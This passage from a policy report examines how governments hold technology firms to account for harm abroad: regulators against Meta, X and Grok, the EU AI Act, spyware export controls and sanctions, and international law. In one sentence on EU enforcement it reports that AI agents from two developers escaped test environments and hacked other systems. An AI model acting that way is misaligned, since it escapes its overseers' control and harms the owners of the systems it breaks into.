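Workers have challenged the bill in court, arguing that the Senate passed it unconstitutionally after industry lobbying (Nderi, *Kenya*, 2025). The National Assembly was still considering it in July 2026, when its majority leader, Kimani Ichung'wah, told members that the bill would extend the legal definition of an employee to remote and outsourced workers (allAfrica, *Kenya*, 2026). Gig workers were asking for changes to three clauses that they say favour foreign investors (Kipruto, *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections*). The liability clause concerns employees' claims, so it wouldn't stop Meareg's case.

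The Kenyan government's fear of losing jobs is reasonable. Meta's moderation work did leave Kenya, and a media investigation later found some of it in Ghana. If Kenya protects moderators and other countries don't, it may lose the work without making any moderator safer. Kenya and Ghana could avoid this by setting the same rules, but each would be tempted to attract companies with weaker ones.

Ride-hailing companies were less able to threaten to leave Kenya, because drivers in Accra can't serve passengers in Nairobi. Uber charged its drivers 25 percent of each fare, and the transport regulator proposed a limit of 15 percent. Uber and its rival Bolt warned that this would drive away investment and got the limit raised to 18 percent in 2022. Uber then went to court to block the rule, but dropped the case after drivers went on strike and said it would comply. Neither company left, but a union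 accused both in 2025 of still charging more than the limit, so the rule may have had less effect than it seems.

A separate bill from 2025 fits the charge of favouritism less well. According to Lawi (2025), it would make clear that people can sue unregistered foreign companies in Kenya. This would weaken the defence that Meta has used. Atieno, Chukunzira and Saba (2026), in *Inside Kenya's Hidden Deals with Big Tech*, counted at least 12 documented engagements between the government and technology companies since 2023, but found that the agreements and negotiations behind many of them remain largely hidden.

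### Regulators that got companies to act

Regulators in larger markets have forced companies to pay or change their products.

| Case | Demand | Company's response | Time taken | Effect elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria and Meta | Pay $220 million and get users' consent before sharing WhatsApp data | Appealed, warned that it might leave, then settled | More than four years from the start of the investigation | None evident |
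| Brazil and X | Block certain accounts, pay fines and name a legal representative | Closed its office, then complied | 39 days after the block began | Account blocks applied in Brazil |
| Malaysia and Grok | Stop Grok from making sexualised images of real people | Added restrictions | 12 days | Some restrictions applied worldwide |
| Indonesia and Grok | The same | Added restrictions and made written commitments | 22 days | The same |

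Nigeria's consumer protection agency began investigating WhatsApp's new privacy terms in 2021. In July 2024 it found, among other things, that Meta gave Nigerians less control over their data than it gave Europeans. This is a rare case of a regulator penalising a company for treating people in one country worse than people in another. A tribunal upheld the agency's $220 million penalty in April 2025.

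Nigeria's data protection commission had separately imposed a $32.8 million penalty and ordered changes to how Meta moved data abroad. Meta told a court it might have to shut down Facebook and Instagram in Nigeria, but it stayed, settled with the commission in October 2025, and reportedly paid the larger penalty too. At $3 per user per quarter, a market with 40 million users would bring in $480 million a year, so paying about $250 million once would be cheaper than leaving. Meta had more reason to resist the rules on data transfers, which would have cost it money every year.

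Brazil acted much faster. In August 2024 X closed its office there after a Supreme Court judge, Alexandre de Moraes, threatened to arrest its legal representative for not blocking accounts accused of spreading disinformation. The closure left the court with no X staff to summon, but Moraes could still cut off access to the network. He ordered telecoms companies to block X, which had roughly 20 million users in Brazil, and set fines for anyone who used a VPN to reach it. He also froze the bank accounts of Starlink, a satellite internet company that Elon Musk controls along with X, and used money from them to pay part of X's fines.

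Musk had called Moraes a dictator, but X named a new representative, blocked the accounts and paid about $5 million. Its rivals had gained millions of Brazilian users in the meantime. Musk had ignored an advertisers' boycott that cost X far more, so losing a large market entirely may have affected him differently from losing revenue.

In the first days of 2026, people were using Grok, the chatbot built into X, to undress women and children in photographs. Malaysia's regulator sent X two notices and complained that X's replies showed it relying mainly on users to report the images. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia did so the next day. On 14 January X said that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing, anywhere in the world. X blocked users from generating similar images from scratch only where such images are illegal.

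The two blocks probably helped, but X was also under pressure in rich markets and at home. Britain's regulator opened an investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general opened another two days later. Reporters found that Grok still produced some sexualised images after the announcement. Indonesia and Malaysia restored access based on the company's promises, and a regulator without its own testing staff would struggle to check whether the company kept them.

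These four cases suggest that blocking a service works faster than fining its owner, at least when the market is large or other countries are making the same demand. Blocking also harms users. Millions of Brazilians lost a source of news for more than five weeks because of a dispute over a small number of accounts. A country of two million people could block a service, impose the same hardship on its citizens, and still get no response from the company.

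### Europe's powers over AI developers

The European Union has the large market and the regulator that most host states lack. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. It can demand documents, test a model, restrict its sale in the Union, and fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $30 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $900 million.

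On 4 December 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Act covers any developer, wherever based, that puts a model on the EU market, so the Commission doesn't need to find a local review centre first. But the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the incidents.

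An investigation may also take years to produce a result. The Commission opened a case against X under the Digital Services Act in December 2023 and issued its first fine, of €120 million, two years later. The Kenyan courts have been slower, but even in two years AI developers would release several generations of models.

This enforcement protects people outside Europe only as a side effect. The Act defines the "systemic risk" of a powerful model by its impact on the Union's market, so harm to Kenyans isn't by itself a reason to act. Kenyans will benefit if the Commission makes a developer fix a dangerous fault in a model they also use, but they may not if the developer can satisfy the Commission with a filter for European users.

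In October 2026 a Kenyan Senate committee rejected the country's first AI bill over concerns that its penalties and compliance rules could stifle local innovation (Ngugi 2026, *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*). A law aimed at large American companies can be hardest on a Nairobi start-up that can't afford a compliance department. Exempting companies below a certain revenue or number of users would reduce this problem.

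### When one market's rules spread

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of European rules through companies' own choices. Bradford argues that the effect requires a large market, a capable regulator, strict rules, customers who can't easily move elsewhere, and a product that companies can't cheaply divide between markets. The last condition resembles the distinction between shared and separable safeguards.

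A company compares the profit it would lose by applying a safety rule everywhere with the cost of keeping a separate version for the regulated market. Suppose applying a European rule worldwide would cost a developer $30 million a year outside Europe. If maintaining a separate European model would cost $40 million a year, the developer applies the rule everywhere. If a $2 million location check would achieve the same separation, it applies the rule only in Europe.

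Apple has changed its products worldwide to meet one EU rule and only within the EU to meet another. The EU required a common charging port on phones, and Apple put one on new iPhones worldwide in 2023 because separate hardware would have been expensive to make and distribute. When the EU also required it to allow rival app stores, Apple allowed them only there, since it could use software to limit the change to the EU. Keeping rival stores out elsewhere also protected its commission on sales.

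Privacy rules spread unevenly for similar reasons. When the EU's data protection law came into force in 2018, Microsoft promised to extend the law's main privacy rights to customers worldwide. Facebook moved about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from contracts with its Irish company to ones with its American company, which put them beyond the reach of the new law. Facebook depended more than Microsoft on personal data for advertising, so it had more to lose from extending those rights.

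In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy. It restored access four weeks later with three changes, each covering a different group of users. People signing up in Italy faced an age check, EU users could fill out a form to object to training on their data, and all users could turn off chat history. The chat history setting was useful to customers everywhere and cost little to offer.

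Meta confined the safeguards from its settlement with American states in the same way. The company may have worried that a feature it offered voluntarily in Brazil would become a legal minimum there. If enough countries demand the same change, withholding it from the rest becomes more trouble than offering it everywhere, so smaller countries have a reason to copy one another's rules closely.

A developer can also keep its product out of a market with strict rules. Meta's licences for some Llama models that handle both images and text excluded users based in the EU. This protected Europeans from any faults in those models but denied them the benefits, and it gave people elsewhere no extra protection.

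Even a rule that spreads may protect people unequally. Suppose the EU required developers to show that their models refuse dangerous requests in all 24 of its official languages, and developers sold the same model everywhere. Portuguese speakers in Brazil or Mozambique would get nearly the full benefit, but Hausa speakers would get much less because refusal training carries over poorly to low-resource languages.

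### The same powers used for censorship

A government that can force a platform to protect people can also force it to silence them. In September 2021, just after voting began in Russia's parliamentary election, Apple and Google removed an app that told Russians which candidates had the best chance of beating the ruling party. Russian officials had threatened to prosecute the companies' local employees. They also used access to the Russian market as leverage, and the companies complied within days.

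Nigeria blocked Twitter for seven months from June 2021, after the company deleted a post by President Muhammadu Buhari that many readers took as a threat against people in the country's south-east. The company was enforcing its rules against incitement, and the host state punished it. The government lifted the ban after saying that Twitter had agreed to open a local office and pay tax, which would make the company easier to control in future disputes. A West African regional court later ruled the ban unlawful.

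Brazil's case is harder to judge, because someone can think X should obey Brazilian courts and still object to what this court ordered. Moraes associated some of the accounts he ordered X to block with threats to democracy, and supporters of the former president, Jair Bolsonaro, had stormed government buildings in January 2023. But some of Moraes's orders were secret, and blocking a whole account stops lawful posts as well as unlawful ones.

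These cases are a reason to be careful about which powers a host state should have. The power to order a company to pay compensation for past harm, or to employ enough people who read Amharic, gives officials less control over speech than the power to remove posts or block sites. But a company that fears large awards may still delete lawful posts to be safe. Independent courts can limit the more dangerous powers, though a victim in Russia couldn't rely on the courts there to do so.

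A 2025 amendment to Kenya's cybercrime law let a government committee disable websites and apps on suspicion. The High Court struck that power down in July 2026, according to ARTICLE 19's *Court Strikes Down Unconstitutional Provisions of Kenya’s Cybercrimes Amendment Act* (2026). ARTICLE 19, a free speech organisation, had opposed the law. It is also an interested party in Meareg's case, where it supports the Kenyan courts' power to hear the claim against Meta.

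## Export controls and sanctions on surveillance technology

When a government tries to buy equipment to watch its critics, the seller's home state can stop the sale by refusing to allow the export. Unlike a lawsuit or a newspaper investigation, a refusal comes before the harm and doesn't depend on the victims knowing about the sale.

### How a licence works

A German company that wants to sell phone-interception equipment to a police force abroad first checks whether the equipment is on a control list. The main list comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that decide by consensus which weapons and "dual-use" goods (those with civilian and military uses) to control. *Export Controls and Spyware* (Bromley and Maletta, 2025), a study for the research institute SIPRI, describes five kinds of surveillance tool that the group has added to its list since 2012: phone interception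 equipment, systems that monitor internet traffic, software for breaking into devices, software that analyses intercepted messages, and tools that get data out of locked phones.

If the product is on the list, the company applies to its national licensing authority, stating what it wants to sell, to whom, and what the buyer will use it for. An EU authority must consider the human rights criteria that member states apply to arms exports. Since April 2025, the criteria have required states to refuse a licence if there is a clear risk that the goods might "facilitate" internal repression, not only if they might be used to commit it. This change matters for surveillance because an interception system can lead police to a person they then torture, even though the system injures nobody directly.

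If the authority refuses to allow a sale, it tells the other member states. Any state considering an essentially identical sale must consult the one that refused, which makes it harder for the buyer to get the same equipment from another member state. The company can often challenge the refusal in court, where the authority may have to show that the risk was real.

A licensing authority can attach conditions to a licence and inspect the goods after delivery. An inspector can check that a machine is still in the police headquarters it went to, but can't easily tell whose calls it has intercepted. Controlling the supplier's maintenance work may be more useful. Germany has required licences for technical support of exported surveillance tools since 2015, but the EU-wide regulation has no such rule.

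Licensing works less well if nothing physical crosses a border. A company can keep its software on its own servers and let a foreign police force log in. Bromley and Maletta report that governments are still working out how export controls should apply to such services.

### Lists, catch-alls and blacklists

Governments use four main measures against surveillance companies.

| Measure | What triggers it | What it does |
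|---|---|---|
| Control list | The product fits a technical description | The seller needs a licence to export it |
| EU catch-all | An unlisted tool for covert surveillance may be intended for repression | The seller needs a licence for that sale |
| US Entity List | The US government names a foreign organisation | Anyone sending it American goods or technology needs a licence, which officials usually refuse |
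| Financial sanctions | The US Treasury names a person or company | Its American assets are frozen, and Americans may not do business with it |

The Entity List restricts what a company can buy but doesn't control its sales. The spyware vendor NSO, for example, gets its export licences from Israel, so the United States can't refuse them, but it can make it harder for NSO to get American computers and software. Americans may still invest in a company on the Entity List, but not in one under financial sanctions.

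Since 2011, the EU has also used country-wide sanctions to restrict sales of monitoring equipment to Iran, Syria, Myanmar, Venezuela, Belarus and Russia.

The EU added its catch-all control for unlisted surveillance tools in 2021 because companies can invent new products faster than 42 states can agree on a list. An authority can invoke the control by telling an exporter to apply for a licence. An exporter must also notify the authority if its own checks show that a product may be intended for repression. Bromley and Maletta found no reports of an authority invoking the control or an exporter notifying an authority. By October 2024, five member states automatically required licences for some unlisted surveillance tools.

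The lack of notifications isn't surprising, because a company could lose the sale if it investigates its customer and finds a problem, and it has nothing to report if it doesn't investigate. The German authority has tried to prevent this by warning exporters that "passivity does not protect", according to Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026). But the authority would still have to find out about the sale and show that the company ignored an obvious sign.

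### What the EU's licence figures show

The table's figures for 2015 to 2022 are totals across the categories of surveillance tool that Bromley and Maletta list. The later figures come from the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026).

| Year | Licences or applications | Denials |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 115 licences | not available |
| 2016 | 139 licences | 17 |
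| 2017 | 192 licences | 34 |
| 2018 | 160 licences | not available |
| 2019 | 44 licences | 81 |
| 2020 | 37 licences | 32 |
| 2021 | 115 licences | 35 |
| 2022 | 288 applications | 37 |
| 2023 | 330 licences | 20 |
| 2024 | 293 licences, from 320 applications | 13 |

At face value, member states refused 65 percent of the cases they decided in 2019 and 4 percent in 2024. Authorities may have become more lenient, or companies may have stopped applying to sell to countries where they expected a refusal. The figures can't show which explanation is right. The 2022 total counts applications, some of which failed, while the totals for the surrounding years count licences. The list gained two categories in the middle of the period, and only 14 of the 27 member states supplied data for 2022. A single licence may cover one device or a national system, and the Commission doesn't publish the value of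 the surveillance exports it counts.

The European Commission doesn't publish which surveillance tool went to which country. Its January 2024 guidelines tell member states to report tools and destinations in separate lists, so the data show that companies applied to export to 71 destinations in 2024 but not what they wanted to send to each. The Commission told Human Rights Watch that so few companies export these tools that fuller data could reveal their identities. Human Rights Watch replies that the law requires the fuller data, and that it never asked for company names.

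Human Rights Watch sent freedom of information requests to all 27 EU member states. Seven supplied data. France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Spain, which are among the largest exporters, refused or didn't answer. The data showed that Bulgaria had licensed intrusion software, interception systems or both for export to Azerbaijan in 2022, after researchers had documented Azerbaijani surveillance of journalists and activists. Poland had licensed interception systems for Rwanda in 2023. The Polish ministry said its review had found no risk of human rights abuse there, though Rwandan authorities had reportedly used Pegasus against journalists and dissidents since at least 2017.

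This suggests that the risk assessment is weak, since few countries have a better-documented record of spying on dissidents than Rwanda, but it does not prove that Rwandan police misused the Polish equipment. Human Rights Watch's follow-up, *Bulgaria Licensed Surveillance Exports to Rights Violators* (2026), found that Bulgaria had approved exports to several such countries between 2018 and 2023. The regulation tells states to consider human rights, but they can do so and still approve a sale. The exporter and its staff are constituents of the government that decides, unlike the people under surveillance. One European producer told researchers that export controls had advantages for it, such as more political and economic support from its government.

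Some exports are missing from the figures. At least 15 companies in the EU make tools for extracting data from phones, but member states reported only two licences or applications for them in 2021 and 2022 combined. The Swedish company MSAB sells such tools around the world, including to India. Sweden's licensing authority explained that these tools may fall outside the definition of cyber-surveillance because MSAB didn't design them specially for covert use (the owner of a seized phone usually knows that the police have it).

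### Facial recognition and the AI Act's export gap

Limiting export controls to "covert" surveillance leaves out most of the AI in a safe city. Bromley and Maletta class facial recognition and social media analytics as overt surveillance, which the control lists mostly don't cover. The distinction is a poor guide to harm, because someone at a protest may see the camera without knowing that software has matched their face to an identity register.

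The European Commission proposed controls on biometric tools in 2016, but industry and some member states resisted. Their concern was reasonable, because similar software unlocks phones and checks passports, and a broad rule would burden a lot of harmless trade. In July 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a narrower rule that would have required licences for some exports of facial recognition systems "specially designed for mass-surveillance and crowd scanning". Bromley and Maletta still described this as a proposal in September 2025, and no final rule appears to have followed.

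The European Commission's guidelines of October 2024 name facial and emotion recognition, video surveillance and location trackers as unlisted products that might need a licence under the EU's catch-all control. But the product still has to meet the definition of covert surveillance, and the decision usually starts with the exporter, who would prefer not to ask whether a licence is needed.

The AI Act doesn't close this gap. Since February 2025 it has banned some AI systems in the EU, including those that infer people's religion or political opinions from their faces. Companies may not place these systems on the market, put them into service or use them. The Act defines placing on the market and putting into service as acts that happen in the EU, so a French company that builds such a system and sells it only to a police force in Central Asia does neither. The European Parliament's 2023 draft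 would have applied the bans to EU companies that sold these systems abroad, but the final law left this out. A European company may therefore be able to export a system that is banned in the EU without needing a licence.

The EU could fix this without waiting for the Wassenaar Arrangement, where Russia can block any addition. In September 2025 the Commission for the first time added items to the EU's own list that the international groups had not agreed on, and it could add crowd-scanning systems the same way. It has been reviewing the whole regulation, with a public consultation that ran until 15 October 2026. According to MLex's *European Commission seeks feedback on dual-use export controls* (2026), the Commission said changes might be needed to deal with new security threats and reduce the burden on businesses.

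### NSO and Intellexa after the blacklist

Spyware is the best test of these measures because the United States used nearly all of them against a few small companies. In November 2021 the Commerce Department added two Israeli vendors, NSO and Candiru, to the Entity List, along with a Russian and a Singaporean company. In July 2023 it added four companies from the Intellexa group, which sells Predator, a rival to NSO's Pegasus. In 2024 the Treasury imposed financial sanctions on people and companies linked to Intellexa, and the State Department began refusing visas to people involved in misusing spyware.

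President Biden also used the government's power as a customer. His executive order of March 2023 barred American agencies from using commercial spyware that posed significant security risks to the United States or significant risks of improper use by a foreign government. This gives vendors a financial reason to consider harm to people abroad. A vendor that would earn $10 million from an abusive government but lose $50 million in American business will turn that government down. The order has no such effect on a vendor that never expected American business.

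In 2022 NSO cut about 100 of its 700 jobs, its chief executive stepped down, and the American defence contractor L3Harris abandoned a plan to buy its technology after the White House objected. But the company survived, and in 2025 a group of American investors bought it. They made David Friedman, who was ambassador to Israel in Trump's first term, its executive chairman. In May 2025 the US government declined to take NSO off the Entity List, and SpyLedger's *NSO Group*, an online tracker, shows the listing as active. A digital rights lawyer quoted in TechCrunch's *Critics pan spyware maker NSO’s transparency claims* thinks the company is campaigning to get off the list. NSO's latest transparency report doesn't name any country where it operates.

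Intellexa recovered faster. Insikt Group found that use of Intellexa's Predator spyware dropped sharply after the 2024 sanctions, according to Dark Reading's *Commercial Spyware Use Roars Back Despite Sanctions* (2024). By that September, its researchers had detected new Predator servers in more countries, including Angola and the Democratic Republic of Congo. The new system also hid which governments were using it, so part of the earlier drop may have occurred because customers became harder to detect. In December 2025, Google and Amnesty International reported that Intellexa was still in business.

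Later that month the Treasury lifted its sanctions on three people linked to Intellexa but left those on others in the group in place. It told Reuters that this was part of a "normal administrative process", according to The Hacker News (2025). The Treasury said the three had separated themselves from Intellexa, as reported in Apostol (2025), *U.S. Treasury Lifts Sanctions on Executives Previously Linked to the Intellexa Company*. If that is true, the sanctions partly worked, since they are meant to give people a reason to leave such companies. But critics quoted by The Record asked to see the evidence, and a letter published by the US Senate (2026) raised the decision with the secretaries of state and the Treasury.

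The procurement order is still in force, but agencies may be reading it more loosely. In August 2025 the American immigration agency ICE revived a $2 million contract with Paragon, a spyware company founded in Israel. The Biden administration had paused the contract to check whether it complied with the order.

### Whether total use fell

Hurting one vendor doesn't necessarily protect the people its customers spy on. Suppose NSO had 40 government customers, lost 20 of them because of the blacklist, and 15 of those bought spyware from someone else. NSO would have lost half its customers, but the number of those governments with spyware would have fallen only from 40 to 35. Nobody has the real numbers, because researchers can count only the servers and infected phones they find, and vendors work hard to hide both.

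Research on the market suggests that replacement suppliers are available. Bromley and Maletta identified 43 companies in 18 countries that were making spyware in August 2025, more than half of them in Israel, Italy and India. They may have missed some, especially in China and Russia, where there are fewer public sources. Candiru changed its name four times in nine years. FinFisher, a spyware company with a Swiss office, reportedly moved work to countries outside the Wassenaar Arrangement after the arrangement introduced controls on intrusion software, but some companies stayed and applied for licences.

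The sanctions may still have prevented some spying. A government that loses its supplier has to find and pay a new one and train its officers on the new tools, and its targets may be safer in the meantime. Vendors that the United States hasn't listed may also turn down the most abusive customers to stay off the list. These benefits would be hard to measure.

Most governments can't make spyware and have to buy it. If every country with a spyware industry refused to license sales to abusive governments, most of those governments would have to go without it. At least 64 states apply the Wassenaar list. Of the 188 companies that Bromley and Maletta found making any kind of cyber-surveillance tool, 95 percent are based in those states, and China accounts for almost exactly the other 5 percent.

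The Wassenaar Arrangement's control list only obliges sellers to ask permission to export, even though its coverage looks nearly complete. Russia also applies the list but is unlikely to refuse a sale on human rights grounds. Israel is not a member but has generally adopted similar rules. Korzak (2025) notes in *Regulating Commercial Spyware Through Export Controls* that Israel's controls on intrusion software are less strict than those the members agreed to.

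The Pall Mall Process, which Britain and France started in 2024, tries to get governments to use their licensing powers in the same way. Under its Code of Practice of April 2025, states should consider the risk of repression and license intrusion tools only for a specific user with a lawful purpose. The code is voluntary, and 26 states, including the United States, had endorsed it by September 2025. Those 26 states were home to 15 of the 43 spyware makers, nine of them Italian. Israel and India, with 16 between them, had not endorsed it. A government that can't buy from an Italian company can therefore still look elsewhere, though it would have far fewer options if Israel endorsed and enforced the code.

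### Whose interests trigger controls

Researchers had exposed the use of Pegasus against an activist by 2016, but the United States didn't blacklist NSO until 2021. By then foreign governments had used spyware against American officials too. The Commerce Department listed government officials first among the victims, followed by journalists, businesspeople and activists, according to JURIST's *US Department of Commerce restricts Israel spyware company operations* (2021). When the White House issued its procurement order in 2023, it said that spyware had targeted, or was suspected of targeting, at least 50 American government personnel abroad. The Treasury justified its sanctions on Intellexa partly by citing the use of Predator against Americans.

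The timing doesn't prove that officials' own exposure to the spyware was decisive. News organisations had published their joint investigation of Pegasus four months before the blacklisting, and the Biden administration had made opposing digital repression part of its foreign policy. But activists had been complaining about NSO for five years, and a threat to American diplomats gave security agencies a reason to agree with them. Foreign dissidents benefited because the same spyware threatened them and the diplomats, much as they benefited when WhatsApp sued NSO to protect its own service.

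In an earlier dispute, American interests worked against export controls. The Wassenaar states agreed to control intrusion software in 2013, after governments used it against activists during the Arab Spring. The EU soon adopted the new controls. When the Commerce Department proposed its version in 2015, American technology companies and security researchers protested that the wording also covered tools they used to test networks for weaknesses. Korzak describes how the government withdrew the proposal and went back to renegotiate the text. The United States didn't apply the controls until 2021. The critics were right about the wording, and some human rights groups agreed with them. But the harm from the six-year delay fell mainly on people in other countries, who had no comparable way to press for a faster revision.

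The United States has sometimes used export controls to protect foreigners who have no political voice in it. The clearest case involving AI surveillance came in October 2019, when it put the Chinese camera maker Hikvision and several facial recognition companies on the Entity List over the repression of Uyghurs. The listing cut the companies off from some American parts but didn't stop them selling cameras, and Hikvision still supplies African governments. China is also a rival of the United States, so the listing served American strategic interests as well as those of the Uyghurs.

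Governments can stop adding companies to export control lists when their strategy changes. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that a panel of American agencies approved more than 100 additions to the Entity List, but the Trump administration held them back to avoid friction with Beijing. These weren't mainly surveillance cases, but a surveillance company's victims would depend on the same kind of decision.

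Masnick and Cushing report in *Entity list* that members of Congress asked the Commerce Department in September 2026 to blacklist Appin, an Indian company that hacks people for paying clients. Export licensing may not apply to such a company, because it can break into an email account without exporting any controlled product. Reuters had reported that Appin stole secrets from executives, politicians, military officials and wealthy people around the world. Those victims can get a government's attention much more easily than a Rwandan dissident can.

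## Treaties, trade bargaining and international bodies

Export controls protect people abroad only if the seller's government chooses to use them. An older rule of international law, the "no-harm rule", forbids a state from letting anyone use its territory to harm another state, but governments rarely invoke it against each other. In trade talks, the United States has pressed other countries to drop rules that cost its technology companies money.

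### The no-harm rule

In the 1920s and 1930s, a private smelter at Trail, British Columbia, gave off sulphur dioxide that drifted south and damaged crops and trees in Washington State. The American farmers had no vote in Canada, and courts in British Columbia would not hear claims about damage to foreign land, so the US government took up the case. Arbitrators awarded the United States $78,000 in 1938. In 1941 they imposed emission controls on the smelter and held that no state may let anyone use its territory to cause serious injury by fumes in another state, if there is "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury.

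The rule now binds every state, even without a treaty. Maljean-Dubois describes it as an obligation of due diligence, meaning that a state must take reasonable care to prevent harm but need not guarantee that none occurs. Besson (2023), in *Due Diligence in International Law*, lists what reasonable care depends on, including what the state knew, what it could do, how far it controlled the source of the danger, and how severe the harm could be. Coco and Dias (2023), in *‘Handle with Care’*, apply due diligence obligations to AI.

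Suppose Ethiopia invoked the rule against the United States over Facebook posts that incited killings. According to CCDCOE's *Transboundary harm*, a guide to international law online, a state is responsible only for wrongful conduct attributable to it. Meta's staffing decisions aren't attributable to the American government, so Ethiopia would have to show that the government itself failed to take reasonable care. American officials had little information about Facebook's failings in Ethiopia until Haugen's leak in 2021, after much of the violence had happened.

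Ethiopia would also have to prove causation. The Trail arbitrators could rely on measurements of gas and damaged trees, whereas nobody has shown how many killings in Ethiopia depended on Facebook. AI adds a further difficulty because the internal workings of machine-learning systems are often hard to explain (Marques 2026, *Artificial Intelligence, Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace*).

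The UN's International Law Commission tried to cover harm that occurs even when nobody has broken a rule. According to the UN's history of the project, the commission took it up in 1978 and finished in 2006, with articles on preventing harm and principles on sharing the losses. The articles would forbid a state from giving injured people less access to its courts because the injury happened abroad, which is the protection the American farmers needed. But states never turned them into a treaty, and the articles cover only activities whose physical consequences cross a border. That includes sulphur dioxide pollution but probably not a chatbot's false medical advice. Governments also disagree about whether due diligence is binding for harm done through computer networks, and in UN talks they have treated it as voluntary.

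Even when a claim is strong, a government has to be willing to bring it. China, for example, won't sue a European country for selling it cameras to watch Uyghurs. Some treaties let an uninvolved state sue, as the Gambia did in 2019 when it brought a case against Myanmar under the Genocide Convention over the treatment of the Rohingya. But the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and the United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s.

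### What the existing instruments offer

| Instrument | Who has duties | What people abroad get | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe AI convention | States that ratify it, once it is in force | Little, unless a member state chooses to cover its companies' conduct abroad | Negotiation between member states |
| Draft UN treaty on business and human rights | Nobody yet | A right to sue in the company's home country | National courts could order compensation |
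| OECD guidelines for multinational companies | Governments must run a complaints office, and companies are asked to cooperate | Mediation and a public statement | No fine or order to pay |
| UN scientific panel on AI | The panel itself, which must report | Evidence their governments can use | Nothing |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Nobody | A meeting where their governments can speak | Nothing |

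The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, wrote the first binding treaty on AI. The Dutch government's record of the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Israel, but only the EU had ratified it by October 2026. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states. The EU isn't a member state, so four more signatories have to ratify, including at least three member states.

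The convention mainly covers AI that governments use, or that companies use on their behalf. For other companies, each state can apply the convention's principles directly, as Norway has said it will, or deal with the risks in some other way. The EU has declared that it will use its AI Act, which covers companies that market or use AI inside the Union. A French company that sells a camera system only to a police force in Central Asia is therefore outside both that declaration and the AI Act's bans.

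The draft UN treaty on business and human rights would do more for such victims. Its 2023 text would require member states to make companies guard against abuses by their business partners, and would let victims sue where the company is based. It would also discourage judges from sending such cases to another country, as a judge in California at first did with the Salvadoran journalists' suit against NSO. But the UN Human Rights Council voted in 2014 to begin negotiations over the opposition of its United States and European members, and states still haven't agreed on a text. If the United States never joined, the treaty would give victims no new right to sue in American courts.

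The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, already has a working but weak complaints procedure. About fifty governments have each promised to run an office that hears complaints against multinational companies, including from people abroad. In 2013 the campaign group Privacy International and others complained to the British office that Gamma International had supplied Bahrain with spyware, which the authorities used against activists. The office found that Gamma lacked the human rights policies and checks that the OECD's guidelines call for, but it could not establish whether Gamma had supplied Bahrain. It could recommend changes but not order them or make Gamma pay the activists.

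This procedure helps people who can't afford a lawsuit, and a public finding gives journalists and investors something to cite. But a company with few consumers can ignore it with few consequences. Canada has tried to add a penalty by having its diplomats withdraw commercial support from companies that refuse to take part.

### What the 2026 meetings produced

In February 2026 the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the 40 members of its scientific panel on AI, with the United States opposed. Oweke, who previously represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, explains that the panel supplies evidence for national and international policy, while the Global Dialogue is a forum for debating it. Developing countries can easily outvote the United States in the General Assembly, but those votes give them no power over an American company.

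Governments held the first Dialogue in Geneva in July. In *From the AI Accountability Gap to a Global Accountability Infrastructure*, Venturini and Meira (2026) report that participants discussed the mines, data workers and natural resources that AI depends on, which are often far from the people who benefit. The panel warned that concentrated control of AI could lead to regulatory capture and a lack of accountability. Venturini and Meira, who work for a Latin American digital rights group and took part in the events, see this recognition as progress but note that the UN still has no permanent way to record AI harms. They want local groups, journalists and unions to supply evidence in a common format before the second Dialogue in 2027.

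A record of this kind would cost much less than a new court. It could help where a company underestimates the harm it does, but not where the company already knows about the harm and expects no penalty.

India hosted a global AI summit in New Delhi the same February. Nearly ninety countries and international organisations endorsed a voluntary declaration that dealt mostly with spreading access to AI. Leading AI companies also promised to test their models better across languages and cultures and to share aggregate data on how people use AI. The testing would help Hausa or Burmese speakers if companies published the results, because outsiders could then compare them. But nobody can penalise a company that leaves a language out. The Pall Mall Process on spyware also has no way to penalise participants that break their commitments.

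### When the home state defends its companies

A home state can also make it expensive for a host state to protect its own people. Suppose a platform rule would spare a country $90 million of harm a year, but the platform's home state threatens a tariff that would cost the country's exporters $200 million. A government that counted all its citizens equally would drop the rule. But a government may drop the rule even if the tariff would cost less than the harm, because exporters know what they would lose and can lobby, while the people the rule would protect may not know that it would protect them.

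The main American tool is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the government respond to foreign practices that are unreasonable or discriminatory and burden American commerce. In July 2025 the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) opened an investigation of Brazil, partly over what it called "attacks on American social media companies" (USTR, 2025). It found against Brazil in June 2026. Crowell & Moring's *USTR Finds Certain Brazilian Practices in Six Issue Areas Actionable* (2026) lists Brazil's 2024 block of X among the findings.

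USTR (2026) objects that Brazilian courts secretly ordered companies to remove political posts and suspend the profiles of people living in the United States, sometimes worldwide, and forbade the companies to tell the users. When companies refused, the courts fined them and restricted their access to bank accounts. An American whose profile disappears worldwide has no vote in Brazil, so the American complaint resembles the one Ethiopians make about Facebook.

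The claim that Brazil singles out American companies is weaker. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, told the investigators that Brazilian courts had issued similar orders against TikTok (before its sale to American investors), Kwai and Telegram. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports some of the findings but wants negotiated reform instead of tariffs, since nearly 6,500 small American businesses rely on Brazilian imports.

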